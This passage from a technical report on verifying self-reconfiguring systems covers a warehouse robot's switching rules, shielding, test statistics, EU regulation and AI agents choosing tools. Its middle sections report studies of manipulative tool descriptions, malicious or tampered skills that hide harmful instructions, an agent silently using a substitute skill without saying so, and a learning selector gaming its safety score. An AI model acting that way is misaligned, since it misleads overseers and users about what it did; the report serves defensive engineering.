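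*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a condition that depends on the error instead of the clock. Each time a module stops, the core records the value of that module's measure. It lets the module start again only if the value is now lower than the recorded one. In the example, slow driving first stops at y = −3.0, with V₁ = 9.1. At x = −9.1, where the selector would switch back to it, V₁ is about 820, so the core blocks the switch and fast driving continues. After another quarter-turn, V₁ is down to 7.4 and slow driving may start again. The wait between switches can therefore be as short as about one time unit instead of 11.5. Branicky's condition guarantees that the error stays within limits, but not that it disappears, and it works only if the robot can measure x and y reliably.

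The switch to the fallback needs to be handled separately, because the core must never block it. After switching, the robot should stay in the fallback until its error is small.

### Fewer switches, at better moments

Designers can allow only some of the 380 switches. If the manager changes one module at a time and passes only through permitted configurations, the robot has 80 direct switches and can still reach every configuration from every other. Changing several modules then takes several steps, so the engineers must also check how long the robot spends in the intermediate configurations.

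Alternatively, the robot could stop, lower its fork, switch everything off and only then start the modules it needs. Every change would go through this parked configuration, which leaves 38 possible switches, 19 into it and 19 out of it. All of them would happen with the fork down and the wheels still, which would eliminate the weaving problem and most of the unfinished work. If each change took 20 seconds and the robot made ten an hour, it would lose a little over three minutes per hour. DIANA uses an extreme form of this approach by rebooting the aircraft's computers at the gate.

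Engineers could settle whether switching is safe in a system like this with a definition of each safe point that includes the hardware, a model check of the manager with interruptions at every step, and a check that the stated data survives each switch. They can also test each of the 38 switches on the real robot. If any switches happen while the robot is moving, they also need a calculated dwell time or a measure that shrinks whichever module is running.

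The pipeline robot that loses a thruster cannot park before it switches controllers. It has to switch while the current pushes it off course, perhaps during a task that will never finish because it needs the failed thruster. Its engineers have to show that the new controller can take over from any position and speed the robot might have at that moment, and that the software can abandon the old task cleanly. If they can show this only for gentle currents, the permitted switches have to depend on the current as well as on the configuration.

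## Can the part that chooses be trusted?

Fast driving is safe in an empty aisle and dangerous in one where people are walking. Engineers can therefore test every configuration and every switch and still have an unsafe robot, because the selector may pick a sound configuration at the wrong time. What they can prove about its choices depends on how it makes them:

| Selector | What engineers can prove | What they cannot prove |
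|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | Which configuration follows from each reading | That the readings are right and the rules suit every situation |
| Maximises a score | That the choice has the highest score and meets the stated limits | That the score includes everything that matters |
| Learns from experience | That other software keeps it within limits | How it will choose in unfamiliar situations |
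| Is a language model | That it can call only the tools on its list | Which tool it will call for a new request |

### Repeated switching at a battery threshold

A selector that follows rules is the easiest kind to inspect. If its rules depend on four true-or-false conditions, there are 16 cases, and a program can confirm that each leads to exactly one permitted configuration. But a selector that gets every case right can still fail because its readings fluctuate.

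Suppose the robot switches energy saving on when the battery reading is below 30 per cent and off when it is 30 or higher. The gauge can be wrong by up to 2 points either way, so while the true charge falls from 32 to 28 per cent, a reading can land on either side of the threshold. If the errors are evenly spread, the chance of a reading below 30 at a true charge of c per cent is

p = (32 − c)/4

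and the chance that two successive readings land on opposite sides is 2p(1 − p). Over the whole range, this averages one third. A robot that uses 10 points of charge per hour spends 24 minutes in the range. If it takes a reading every 10 seconds, it gets 144 readings and switches about 48 times. Fast driving cannot run with energy saving, so it may go on and off as well, and such rapid switching can make the steering unstable.

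The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using two thresholds. Energy saving turns on when the reading is below 30 per cent and turns off only when the reading is above 35. Because readings can be off by 2 points either way, energy saving can turn on only when the true charge is below 32 per cent and turn off only when the true charge is above 33. A battery in use doesn't gain charge, so energy saving stays on until the robot recharges. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as wide as the full spread of the noise, which is 4 points here. With thresholds of 30 and 33, a true charge of 31.5 per cent could give readings of 29.5 and then 33.5, and the switching would continue.

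The switch may also change the reading. Many gauges estimate the charge partly from the battery's voltage, which recovers when the motors draw less power. If energy saving raises the reading by 4 points, a robot whose actual charge is 31 per cent could read 29, switch, and then read 37, so the gap would have to be 8 points. Engineers can prove that a rule will not oscillate only after they measure how wrong the readings can be and how each switch affects them.

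### A score that leaves people out

A selector that maximises a score can compare all 20 permitted configurations, so it is easy to prove that it picked the one with the highest score. Suppose the designers reward deliveries per hour. A round trip of 240 metres takes 80 seconds at 3 metres per second and 120 seconds at 2 metres per second, and loading and unloading add 40 seconds in both cases. The robot therefore makes 30 deliveries per hour with fast driving and 22.5 without it.

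These figures are the same whether or not people are walking in the aisle, so the selector leaves fast driving switched on. If somebody steps out 4 metres ahead, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second can stop in time. At 3 metres per second, the robot hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second, even if the monitor reacts on time.

The designers might subtract a penalty w for every close pass. If a busy aisle produces three close passes per hour with fast driving and half a pass without it, the scores are

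fast driving: 30 − 3w

ordinary driving: 22.5 − 0.5w

Ordinary driving scores higher than fast driving if w is more than 3, so the designers choose 4. But in an aisle with half as many people, fast driving scores 24 and ordinary driving 21.5, so the software switches fast driving back on even though it could still hit someone.

Limiting which configurations the selector can choose is more reliable here than penalising unsafe choices. Whenever a person may be within 15 metres, the core can remove the four fast-driving configurations from the list and let the selector choose the best of the other 16. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that penalties reduce unsafe behaviour in practice, whereas restricting the available actions can guarantee that a stated rule holds. The guarantee still depends on the core having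 correct information about where people may be. If racks hide people from the sensors, the designers have to mark the whole area as one where people walk.

### Selectors that learn

A learning selector tries different configurations and gradually favours those that score higher. It can therefore exploit mistakes in the scoring that its designers never noticed. For example, the sensors take readings less often when energy saving is on, so they record fewer close passes. The selector may learn to switch energy saving on in crowded aisles, which improves the score without making anyone safer.

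If the selector is a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that it stays within limits over a stated range of inputs. For a large one, they mostly have test results, which cover only the situations they thought to include. If the selector keeps learning after deployment, even those results gradually go out of date. Freezing it prevents this but stops it from correcting its mistakes.

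### AI agents that choose tools

An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program. The program sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as a web search or an email sender. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and returns the result. In this report's terms, the surrounding program is the core, the tools are the modules, and the model is the selector. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works.

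Many agents also use *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code first shows the model only each skill's name and a description of at most 1,536 characters. It loads the full instructions after the model selects the skill. The choice therefore depends on a short text written by whoever supplied the skill.

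An agent that picks from a list can easily become one that writes its own tools. *EarthVerse* (2026) tests agents on earth science problems, and even its smallest catalogue, with six tools, includes one that runs Python code. A model with such a tool can write any function it lacks. An organisation that wants a fixed set of modules has to leave that tool out, or at least isolate it from anything important.

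### How the number of tools affects the choice

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to pick the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200. The share of correct choices roughly followed

accuracy = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with few skills, and κ is the number at which accuracy has halved. For GPT-4o-mini, α was just under 1, κ was about 92 and γ about 1.7. This gives 90 per cent correct with 20 skills and 20 per cent with 200.

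Newer models can handle more unneeded skills. *SkillCoach* (2026) found that selection became clearly worse at about 45 unneeded skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Claude Opus 4.7. With 50,000 unneeded skills, Opus 4.7 selected none of the right ones in 40 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 60 per cent.

Agents have little trouble choosing from a small set of clearly different tools. In *SPRING-5* (2026), increasing the number of tools from one to ten made no consistent difference. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, a small library of robot skills, and all four ranked the matching skill first for every task. Larger catalogues moderately reduce performance. *EarthVerse* agents scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six, though the decline was not steady. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape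 of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), adding 50 random tools reduced the share of task requirements that GPT-5.6-Luna fulfilled from 76.4 to 70.0 per cent. When the tools were grouped by function, it fulfilled 74.5 per cent.

Having similar skills to choose from harms selection more than having many. *SkillCoach* rates each selection from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and unneeded skills. With 50 unneeded skills in the library, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right ones.

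The most common mistake in a large library may be to use no skill at all. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open-weight models 82 tasks together with the skills they needed, and then added 1,000 irrelevant skills:

| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| Needed skills that the agent loaded | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Runs in which it loaded no skill | 9.3% | 51.6% |
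| Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | 51.6% | 38.6% |

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to choose skills without doing the task, the models still found 73.9 per cent of the needed ones among the 1,000. Making the choice a separate first step brought the share of solved tasks back to 51.6 per cent. *Skill-Use* (2026) likewise found, with libraries of up to 30 skills, that in most failed runs the model had not used any skill.

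A separate first step can leave out a tool that the agent later needs, so the length of the shortlist matters. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, adjusted the length to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent when it always saw five tools. On their largest collection, of 3,251 tools, the adjusted lists contained the right tool slightly less often than lists of five.

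These rates are good enough for many office tasks. They are very weak evidence that a selector can be trusted with a safety function, because one that is right 93 per cent of the time makes seven mistakes in every hundred choices.

### Two skills for the same job

An agent can finish its task with the wrong skill without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues tested three Claude models on 312 pairs of real skills that do the same job. In one pair, the user's skill saves a note about unfinished work and forbids any change to the project's version history. After the team added a similar skill, the agent used that one instead, recorded the work in the version history, and did not mention which skill it had used.

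On average, adding a similar skill reduced use of the intended one from about 70 per cent of runs to about 50 per cent. Adding an unrelated skill reduced it by only 5.9 percentage points. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. When an agent used the similar skill instead of the intended one, its final reply named that skill only 0.9 per cent of the time.

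A skill can interfere even when it isn't running. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes an agent that correctly answered 37.7 per cent to a question about customs duties when it had no skills. With any of three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.8 per cent, although it never opened a skill. Reading the skills' descriptions was enough to change its answer. Most tests of the warehouse robot can leave out a module that is off, but a language model's configuration has to include every description the model reads, which makes it much harder to show that modules are independent.

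Yan and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, adding a fixed check to the surrounding program. The check blocked the model's first attempt to open the similar skill and directed it to the intended one. The model switched in 96 per cent of 179 cases. This is a good use of a small monitor, but somebody has to decide beforehand which skill the model should use.

### Descriptions that work like advertising

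Suppliers have an incentive to write descriptions that make a model choose their tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools and changed only the description of one. When they combined several changes, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than ten times as often as the other.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated praise from useful information and fixed the main analysis before collecting data. Praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. It also led them to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, such as 3 email recipients when the user needed 120, GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 16 per cent of trials without praise and 51 per cent with it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that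 covered the wrong region or language.

The order of the list can matter as much as the text. When descriptions were identical in Wang's study, the first tool's share of selections was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In one comparison in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), all five models picked the first of two tools in at least 92 per cent of trials. But Yan and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the choice by only 0.6 points. Their skills had different descriptions, and Wang found that order matters most when the descriptions give the model no basis for choosing.

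Warning models about commercial tools changed the behaviour of only one of the five tested in an earlier experiment by Wang. Changing the tool listings worked better. When they gave each tool's limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices rose from 49 to 88 per cent. An organisation can do this for its own list of tools without changing the model.

Attackers can also exploit misleading descriptions. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), every tested model chose copies of skills with misleading descriptions more often than the originals, and two chose the copies more than 80 per cent of the time.

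### False readings

An attacker may be able to make a self-changing system misbehave without breaking into any module. Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers have to protect the adaptation process and its policies as well as the system they control. In the warehouse, a false report that the depth camera has failed could cause the selector to turn on remote assistance, which opens the robot to instructions over the network. Each part would work as designed, and the resulting configuration would be permitted.

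*A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (2021) gives the example of a water tank whose level indicator sends the opposite of the true reading. The valve and pump still work, but they do the wrong thing. The paper proposes making their actions depend partly on the likelihood that somebody has compromised the indicator.

Comparing independent sensors helps against faults and also makes this kind of attack harder. The robot can check the battery gauge against a running total of the current it has drawn, and the camera against the laser scanner. If two readings don't match, the core can reject any configuration that depends on the doubtful one. This does not help if the attacker controls both sensors, and an attacker who controls only one can still cause enough mismatches to keep the robot from working.

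### Tampered and updated modules

Someone may also tamper with a module or supply a harmful one from the start. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in about 150,000. Both shares are well under one per cent, but these figures include only the skills that the researchers detected and confirmed. The share can be much higher in a single registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly a fifth of its contents.

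Automatic scanning is of limited help. Of the 400 skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 came from registries that already had security checks. *Context Matters* (2026) also found large differences between the scanners of three marketplaces, which flag 46.8, 23 and 6 per cent of their skills as suspicious, so some of them probably raise many false alarms.

*Signing* is the standard defence against tampering. The supplier attaches a digital signature to the module, and the core uses it to confirm who released the module and that nobody has changed it since. A signature does not show that the module is harmless, because a dishonest supplier can sign a harmful one. Blocking known offenders is not enough either. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem, found that offenders republish the same skill under new names and authors.

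A new version from a trusted supplier also carries a valid signature, even if nobody in the organisation has tested it. Revisions are common enough that *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) collected the histories of 3,159 skills. *SkillHarm* (2026) includes tests in which a skill changes during one task and does harm in the next. The core should therefore accept only the exact version the organisation approved, and check for it at every load. For an AI agent, the approved version must include the skill's description, because changing the description alone can change which skill the agent chooses.

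*Least privilege* limits the damage by giving each module only the permissions it needs. The robot's load-lifting module doesn't need access to the network or the steering. But a tampered version could still drop a pallet, because it needs permission to move the fork. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested such limits against attacks that hide harmful instructions in an otherwise legitimate skill. Across three agents, the limits reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent.

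### Making every available choice safe

It would matter much less how well the selector chooses if it had no unsafe options. Let S be the set of situations in which the system is safe and can remain so. For each situation s in S, let A(s) be the list of choices that the core allows. Safety does not depend on the selector if

- A(s) always contains at least one choice, and
- every choice in A(s) leads to another situation in S, whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions.

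A system that starts in S is then still in S after its first choice and, by the same argument, after every later one. This holds whether the selector is a set of rules, a trained network or a coin toss. A bad selector might leave energy saving on while the robot moves slowly around an empty warehouse, but the robot would only make fewer deliveries, without leaving S.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) puts this into practice. Before each decision, a shield gives the learning program a list of actions that leaves out only those that could endanger the system. The safety guarantee holds during and after learning, whatever the learning method. For the warehouse robot, the description of a situation would have to include the height of the fork, the robot's speed and the time since the last switch. Engineers could then use a model checker that allows the selector to pick any action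 on the list at any moment.

A shield can still be based on a wrong assumption about the surroundings, for example that a wet floor is dry. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) periodically recalculates the shield from what the system has observed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025) lets experts prove a shield safe in advance for different states of knowledge. The shield starts cautiously and allows more as the system learns about its surroundings, but the guarantee is then probabilistic. If engineers can show only that each use of a configuration is very unlikely to cause harm, the core also has to limit how often the selector may use that configuration.

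For AI agents, this approach works where a program can recognise the harm. The surrounding program can block every command that would change the version history, so that ban does not have to depend on which skill the model reads. The wrong figure for customs duties is harder to prevent, because the user asked the agent for a number and no list of allowed actions separates 38.8 from 37.7. If somebody is going to act on that number, safety still depends on how well the selector chooses, and the evidence for that is measured error rates.

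## What an organisation should verify before deployment

An organisation that buys or builds self-changing software should decide before testing what the evidence has to show and which results would make it refuse the system. Otherwise, a team with a delivery date will be tempted to explain away each bad result. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators, requires the operator and the regulator to agree on a plan for the evidence at the start of a project. The plan lists the types of evidence, when the operator will produce them and how each contributes to the safety argument.

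For software that chooses its own configuration, the plan should cover nine claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The list of modules is complete and closed | An inventory with exact versions, and failed attempts to load anything else | The system can download, write or run code that is not on the list |
| No module can alter the core | A hostile test module that fails to change the core or slow it down | A module can write to the core's memory or delay the monitor |
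| Each module keeps its guarantees when its assumptions hold | Tests of each module, and a comparison of its assumptions with what the others guarantee | A permitted configuration breaks an assumption of one of its modules |
| The core enforces the permitted configurations | Requests for permitted and forbidden combinations, sent directly to the module manager | Only the selector checks the rules |
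| Every switch finishes or rolls back | A model check, and interruptions at every step on the real system | An interruption leaves a mixture of two configurations |
| The selector stays within limits on how often it switches and what it can command | Tests with a selector that makes the worst possible requests | Safety depends on the selector choosing well |
| The monitor and fallback work in every configuration | Enough failure-free tests for the stated reliability | A configuration can disable a sensor or brake that they need |
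| Operators can see what is active and stop it | Trials with the people who will do the job | Operators misread the display, or the stop depends on a module |
| The logs allow any moment to be reconstructed | Reconstructions of randomly chosen moments, compared with a separate recording | The log leaves out why the system switched |

The claims also depend on one another. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with heating-system software that has a control function and a monitoring function. Arguing that the software is safe requires evidence that each function works and that the two are independent. Similarly, thousands of successful braking tests lose most of their value if a module can change the braking threshold afterwards.

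The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will make parts of this list law for machines sold in Europe from 20 January 2027. For example, a machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely, and it must record evidence of any change to that software or its configuration.

### Inspecting the warehouse robot

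Suppose the robot's manufacturer has adopted several of the safer designs. The monitor has its own laser scanner and calculates its threshold from the measured speed. Motor control blocks acceleration while the fork is raised, and every switch goes through the parked configuration. All 20 configurations are still permitted.

The inventory lists five modules, each with a version number and a *hash*, a string calculated from the module's file that changes if the file is altered. A tester then tries to install last year's version of the load-lifting module, a copy with one altered character, and a module from another robot. The organisation should also check whether remote assistance lets a distant technician send scripts as well as driving instructions. If it does, the robot can acquire functions that nobody listed, and the organisation should refuse the robot until the manufacturer removes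 that feature.

To test the core, the manufacturer writes a deliberately faulty module that tries to overwrite the braking threshold, uses as much processor time as it can get and floods the internal network with messages. While it runs, somebody pushes a box in front of the robot. If the flood delays braking by half a second, a robot travelling at 3 metres per second goes 1.5 metres too far, even though its threshold is intact.

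A *watchdog*, a hardware timer that triggers a safe response such as stopping the robot unless the software resets it in time, gives some protection against a program that gets stuck. The nuclear task force wants the reset to come from a program with the lowest priority, which runs only when more urgent programs leave it processor time. A program stuck in a loop then prevents the reset.

Comparing the modules' assumptions with their guarantees can reveal the clash between remote assistance and energy saving before anyone drives the robot. Remote assistance might rely on sensor readings at most 0.2 seconds old, while energy saving guarantees only one reading per second. Four of the 20 permitted configurations contain both modules. The manufacturer could forbid the pair, which would leave 16 configurations, or keep the sensors at their full rate whenever remote assistance is on, which would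 keep all 20 but use a little more battery charge.

Checking that the core enforces the rules is easy for a robot this small. A test program requests all 32 combinations from the module manager, which should accept 20 and reject the 12 forbidden ones. The requests have to bypass the selector, because a selector that works correctly would never request those 12. For a system with too many combinations to request, the testers can use pairwise sets and a proof about the manager's code.

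Each of the 38 switches into or out of the parked configuration consists of several steps. If each switch has eight steps, cutting the power once at every step takes 38 × 8 = 304 tests, or about 15 hours at three minutes each. After each test, the robot must restart in the parked configuration with its load secure. Similarly, under the Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not make a machine drop what it is holding or change its settings in an uncontrolled way.

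The core should also check that the hardware has done what the software commanded. In the nuclear task force's example, the program should check both that a valve is open and that it is not closed. For the robot, one sensor could confirm that the fork is down and another that it is not up. If the two disagree, the core should not remove the load-lifting function.

Finally, the testers replace the selector with a program that requests a switch on every pass through the loop, fast driving where people are walking, and a lower braking threshold. The core must reject all of these requests and still let the robot enter its fallback at any moment.

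### How many tests a reliability claim needs

A monitor that fails in one emergency out of 50 has a 13 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. A clean record is therefore weak evidence unless it is long. Engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a *demand*. If the monitor fails with probability p per demand, its chance of passing N independent tests is

(1 − p)ᴺ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the testers need enough tests that a monitor with exactly that failure probability would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

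(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, N is 2,995. If no evidence from one configuration counts for another, the robot needs 20 times as many tests.

| Claimed failure probability per demand | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | 20 configurations at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5,980 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 59,900 |
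| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 599,120 |

A braking test might take two minutes, including the time to put the box back. The 2,995 tests for one configuration would then take about 100 hours, and the 59,900 for all 20 would take almost 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Those tests still would not give 95 per cent confidence in all 20 configurations together. If the monitor failed once per 1,000 demands in every configuration, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed its tests. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take 5,989 tests per configuration, or 119,780 in total.

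All these figures assume that no test fails. A team can plan to tolerate one failure, which raises the number of tests needed for 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to 4,742, but it cannot decide this after seeing the failure. If the engineers repair the monitor instead, they have a different monitor and normally have to restart the count from zero.

The task force lists further assumptions behind such figures: the tests reflect real operating conditions and are independent of one another, and the testers notice every failure. A thousand stops on one dry floor with the same pallet are weak evidence of how the robot will stop on a wet floor or with a heavier load. Testers also have to measure how close the robot came to the box, because a stop that looks fine from a distance may have used up the whole safety margin. Simulated tests are much faster, but the simulator itself needs validation, because an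 error such as overestimating the tyres' grip would affect every test.

Testing soon reaches a practical limit, because supporting a claimed probability of failure of 1 in a million would need about 3 million failure-free tests. The task force's common position 1.13.3.1 is that regulators must treat any claim below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system with "extreme caution".

Manufacturers also cannot get around this limit by multiplying the failure rates of separate systems. Suppose the monitor and a second braking system each fail once in 1,000 demands. They fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are independent, and an oily floor could make both fail. The task force does not accept a claim of high reliability based on several unreliable systems instead of one reliable one.

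Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a fleet. If 100 robots each face 10 emergencies a year, a monitor that fails at that rate would allow about one collision a year. That may be acceptable if the robots only hit racks at walking pace, but not if they hit people.

### When configurations can share tests

Two configurations can share evidence if the modules that differ between them cannot affect the result. If the manufacturer has shown that the robot's braking depends only on the modules for fast driving, load lifting and energy saving, the 20 configurations fall into six groups. Testing all six groups takes 6 × 2,995 = 17,970 tests, or about 600 hours.

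The nuclear task force has a comparable rule for a computer that runs several functions with different reliability targets. The strictest target applies to all the software unless the developer shows that the less reliable functions cannot stop the more reliable ones from working.

An organisation can run fewer tests by dividing a total of 2,995 among the configurations in proportion to their real use. This supports a claim about the average failure rate, but a rare configuration can be much worse. Suppose one configuration accounts for 0.5 per cent of emergencies and the monitor fails in a tenth of them. Only about 15 tests would use that configuration, and there is a 21 per cent chance that all 15 would succeed. Its failures would add 1 in 2,000 to the overall rate, so the claim of 1 in 1,000 could still be true.

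The average also depends on the selector. If an update made the selector use that configuration ten times as often, its failures would rise to 1 in 200 of all demands, five times the claimed limit. An organisation that relies on an average therefore needs the core to cap how often each configuration may run. Otherwise, it has to repeat the calculation whenever the selector changes, which is impractical if the selector keeps learning.

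The task force accepts operating experience from other sites as additional evidence if the functions and the range of inputs are the same, the software versions match and the records separate the operating modes. For example, ten thousand hours in another warehouse where the owner had disabled fast driving provide no evidence about fast driving. The task force does not accept operating experience as proof of good design, or as sufficient evidence by itself.

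### What operators need to see and control

A worker who expects the robot to move at 2 metres per second may step in front of it when it is moving at 3. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to communicate to operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why. A short message such as "Slowing down: camera lens dirty. Remote operator joining in 10 seconds" would do this better than a row of five lights for the five modules, which would explain little.

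To test the display, the organisation can interrupt the robot at random moments and ask operators which functions are active, what the robot will do next and how they would stop it. The statistics are the same as for braking. If different operators give 59 correct answers in a row, the organisation can claim with 95 per cent confidence that operators misread the display less than one time in 20. Many organisations probably deploy machines without even this modest evidence.

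The Regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. An organisation should therefore not count a supervisor who watches a screen all shift as a safeguard against the selector's bad choices. People are more useful for deciding in advance what the robot may do and for stopping it when they see a problem.

The emergency stop must work at all times, whatever the operating mode. For the robot, that means testing it in all 20 configurations and during each of the 38 switches. It must stop the danger without creating another, so the robot must not drop a raised pallet when it stops, and releasing the button must not restart it. When a remote operator has control, other control positions are normally locked out, but the Regulation exempts stop controls, so a worker beside the robot can always stop it.

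People also need a way to keep a module off. If a machine's operating modes need different protective measures, the Regulation requires a mode selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. This is awkward for a machine that chooses its own mode, but the Regulation also allows a machine in automatic mode to change its operating conditions without human intervention if this creates no hazard. The robot could probably satisfy both rules with a key switch that locks fast driving off while somebody cleans the aisle and lets the software choose among the remaining configurations.

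### Logs that can explain a switch

If the robot scrapes a rack, an investigator needs a log of the configuration at that moment, the version of every module, the readings the selector used, the configurations it considered and the reason for its choice. The log also has to include each step of the last switch, any instructions from a remote operator and any action by the monitor. The core should write the log, since a faulty module might report that it is off while it is still running. All entries need timestamps from the same clock, because an error of half a second can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

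A trained selector needs more detailed records. If the selector is a small neural network, an investigator can repeat the choice from the stored inputs and the exact version of the network. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so the log has to contain its answer and the exact tool descriptions it received.

The organisation can test the log before deployment by filming a week of trials and picking 50 moments at random. Someone with only the log describes what the robot was doing at each moment and why, and a colleague compares the descriptions with the film. If a description doesn't match the film, the log is missing something or one of the clocks is wrong.

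The Machinery Regulation sets minimum periods for keeping some of this information. Records of interventions and of new safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. Storage is no obstacle, since one 200-byte entry per second, for 16 hours a day on 300 days a year, adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes a year.

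### What the Machinery Regulation means by a planned change

Under the Regulation, a change made after the machine has gone on the market or into service is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. When the robot switches between configurations that its manufacturer has assessed, the switch is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it.

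Planned changes still need evidence. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover any hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The manufacturer must use that assessment to set the limits of the machine's safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The robot's monitor may use a fixed formula to calculate its threshold from the speed, but a selector that learned to lower the threshold would violate this requirement.

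Some machines also need an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which this is compulsory. Two of them concern safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether these two include a network that stopped learning before it left the factory. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that they do, because the unpredictability comes from the training. Its reading is not official, but a manufacturer that puts a trained network in its braking monitor would be wise to plan for an outside assessment. A trained selector that performs no safety function should fall outside both categories.

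The requirements for explanations and decision records do not mention machine learning, so they might also apply to a robot whose selector follows fixed rules, if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. Since the organisation needs the explanations and records anyway, it has little reason to argue for an exemption.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

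For other systems, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 if the system has a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a new module could bring an older system under the full requirements.

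CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, explains when a change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification. It does if the supplier did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment and the change either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a different operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

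The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the supplier determined them in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. An AI agent with a frozen model does not learn, so this exception does not cover it. The agent probably doesn't need the exception, because choosing among tools that were all part of the initial assessment is a foreseen change, if it is a change to the system at all.

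(The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation do not include the article with this exception. Robot manufacturers should therefore rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification.)

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then starts using it for internal promotions too, feeds it new kinds of data and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer take on the legal obligations of the system's supplier. An organisation that adds a tool to an agent it has bought could take on the same obligations.

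Smaller changes are harder to classify. CERRE mentions a customer who adjusts the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings page, and a supplier who replaces the underlying language model. A sufficiently broad initial assessment may cover both. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

An approved change to one system can also disrupt others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses this estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. But the ward system now receives scores outside the range on which its supplier validated it, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital is in the best position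 to catch this interaction fault, by comparing each system's assumptions with the others' guarantees before it accepts an update.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

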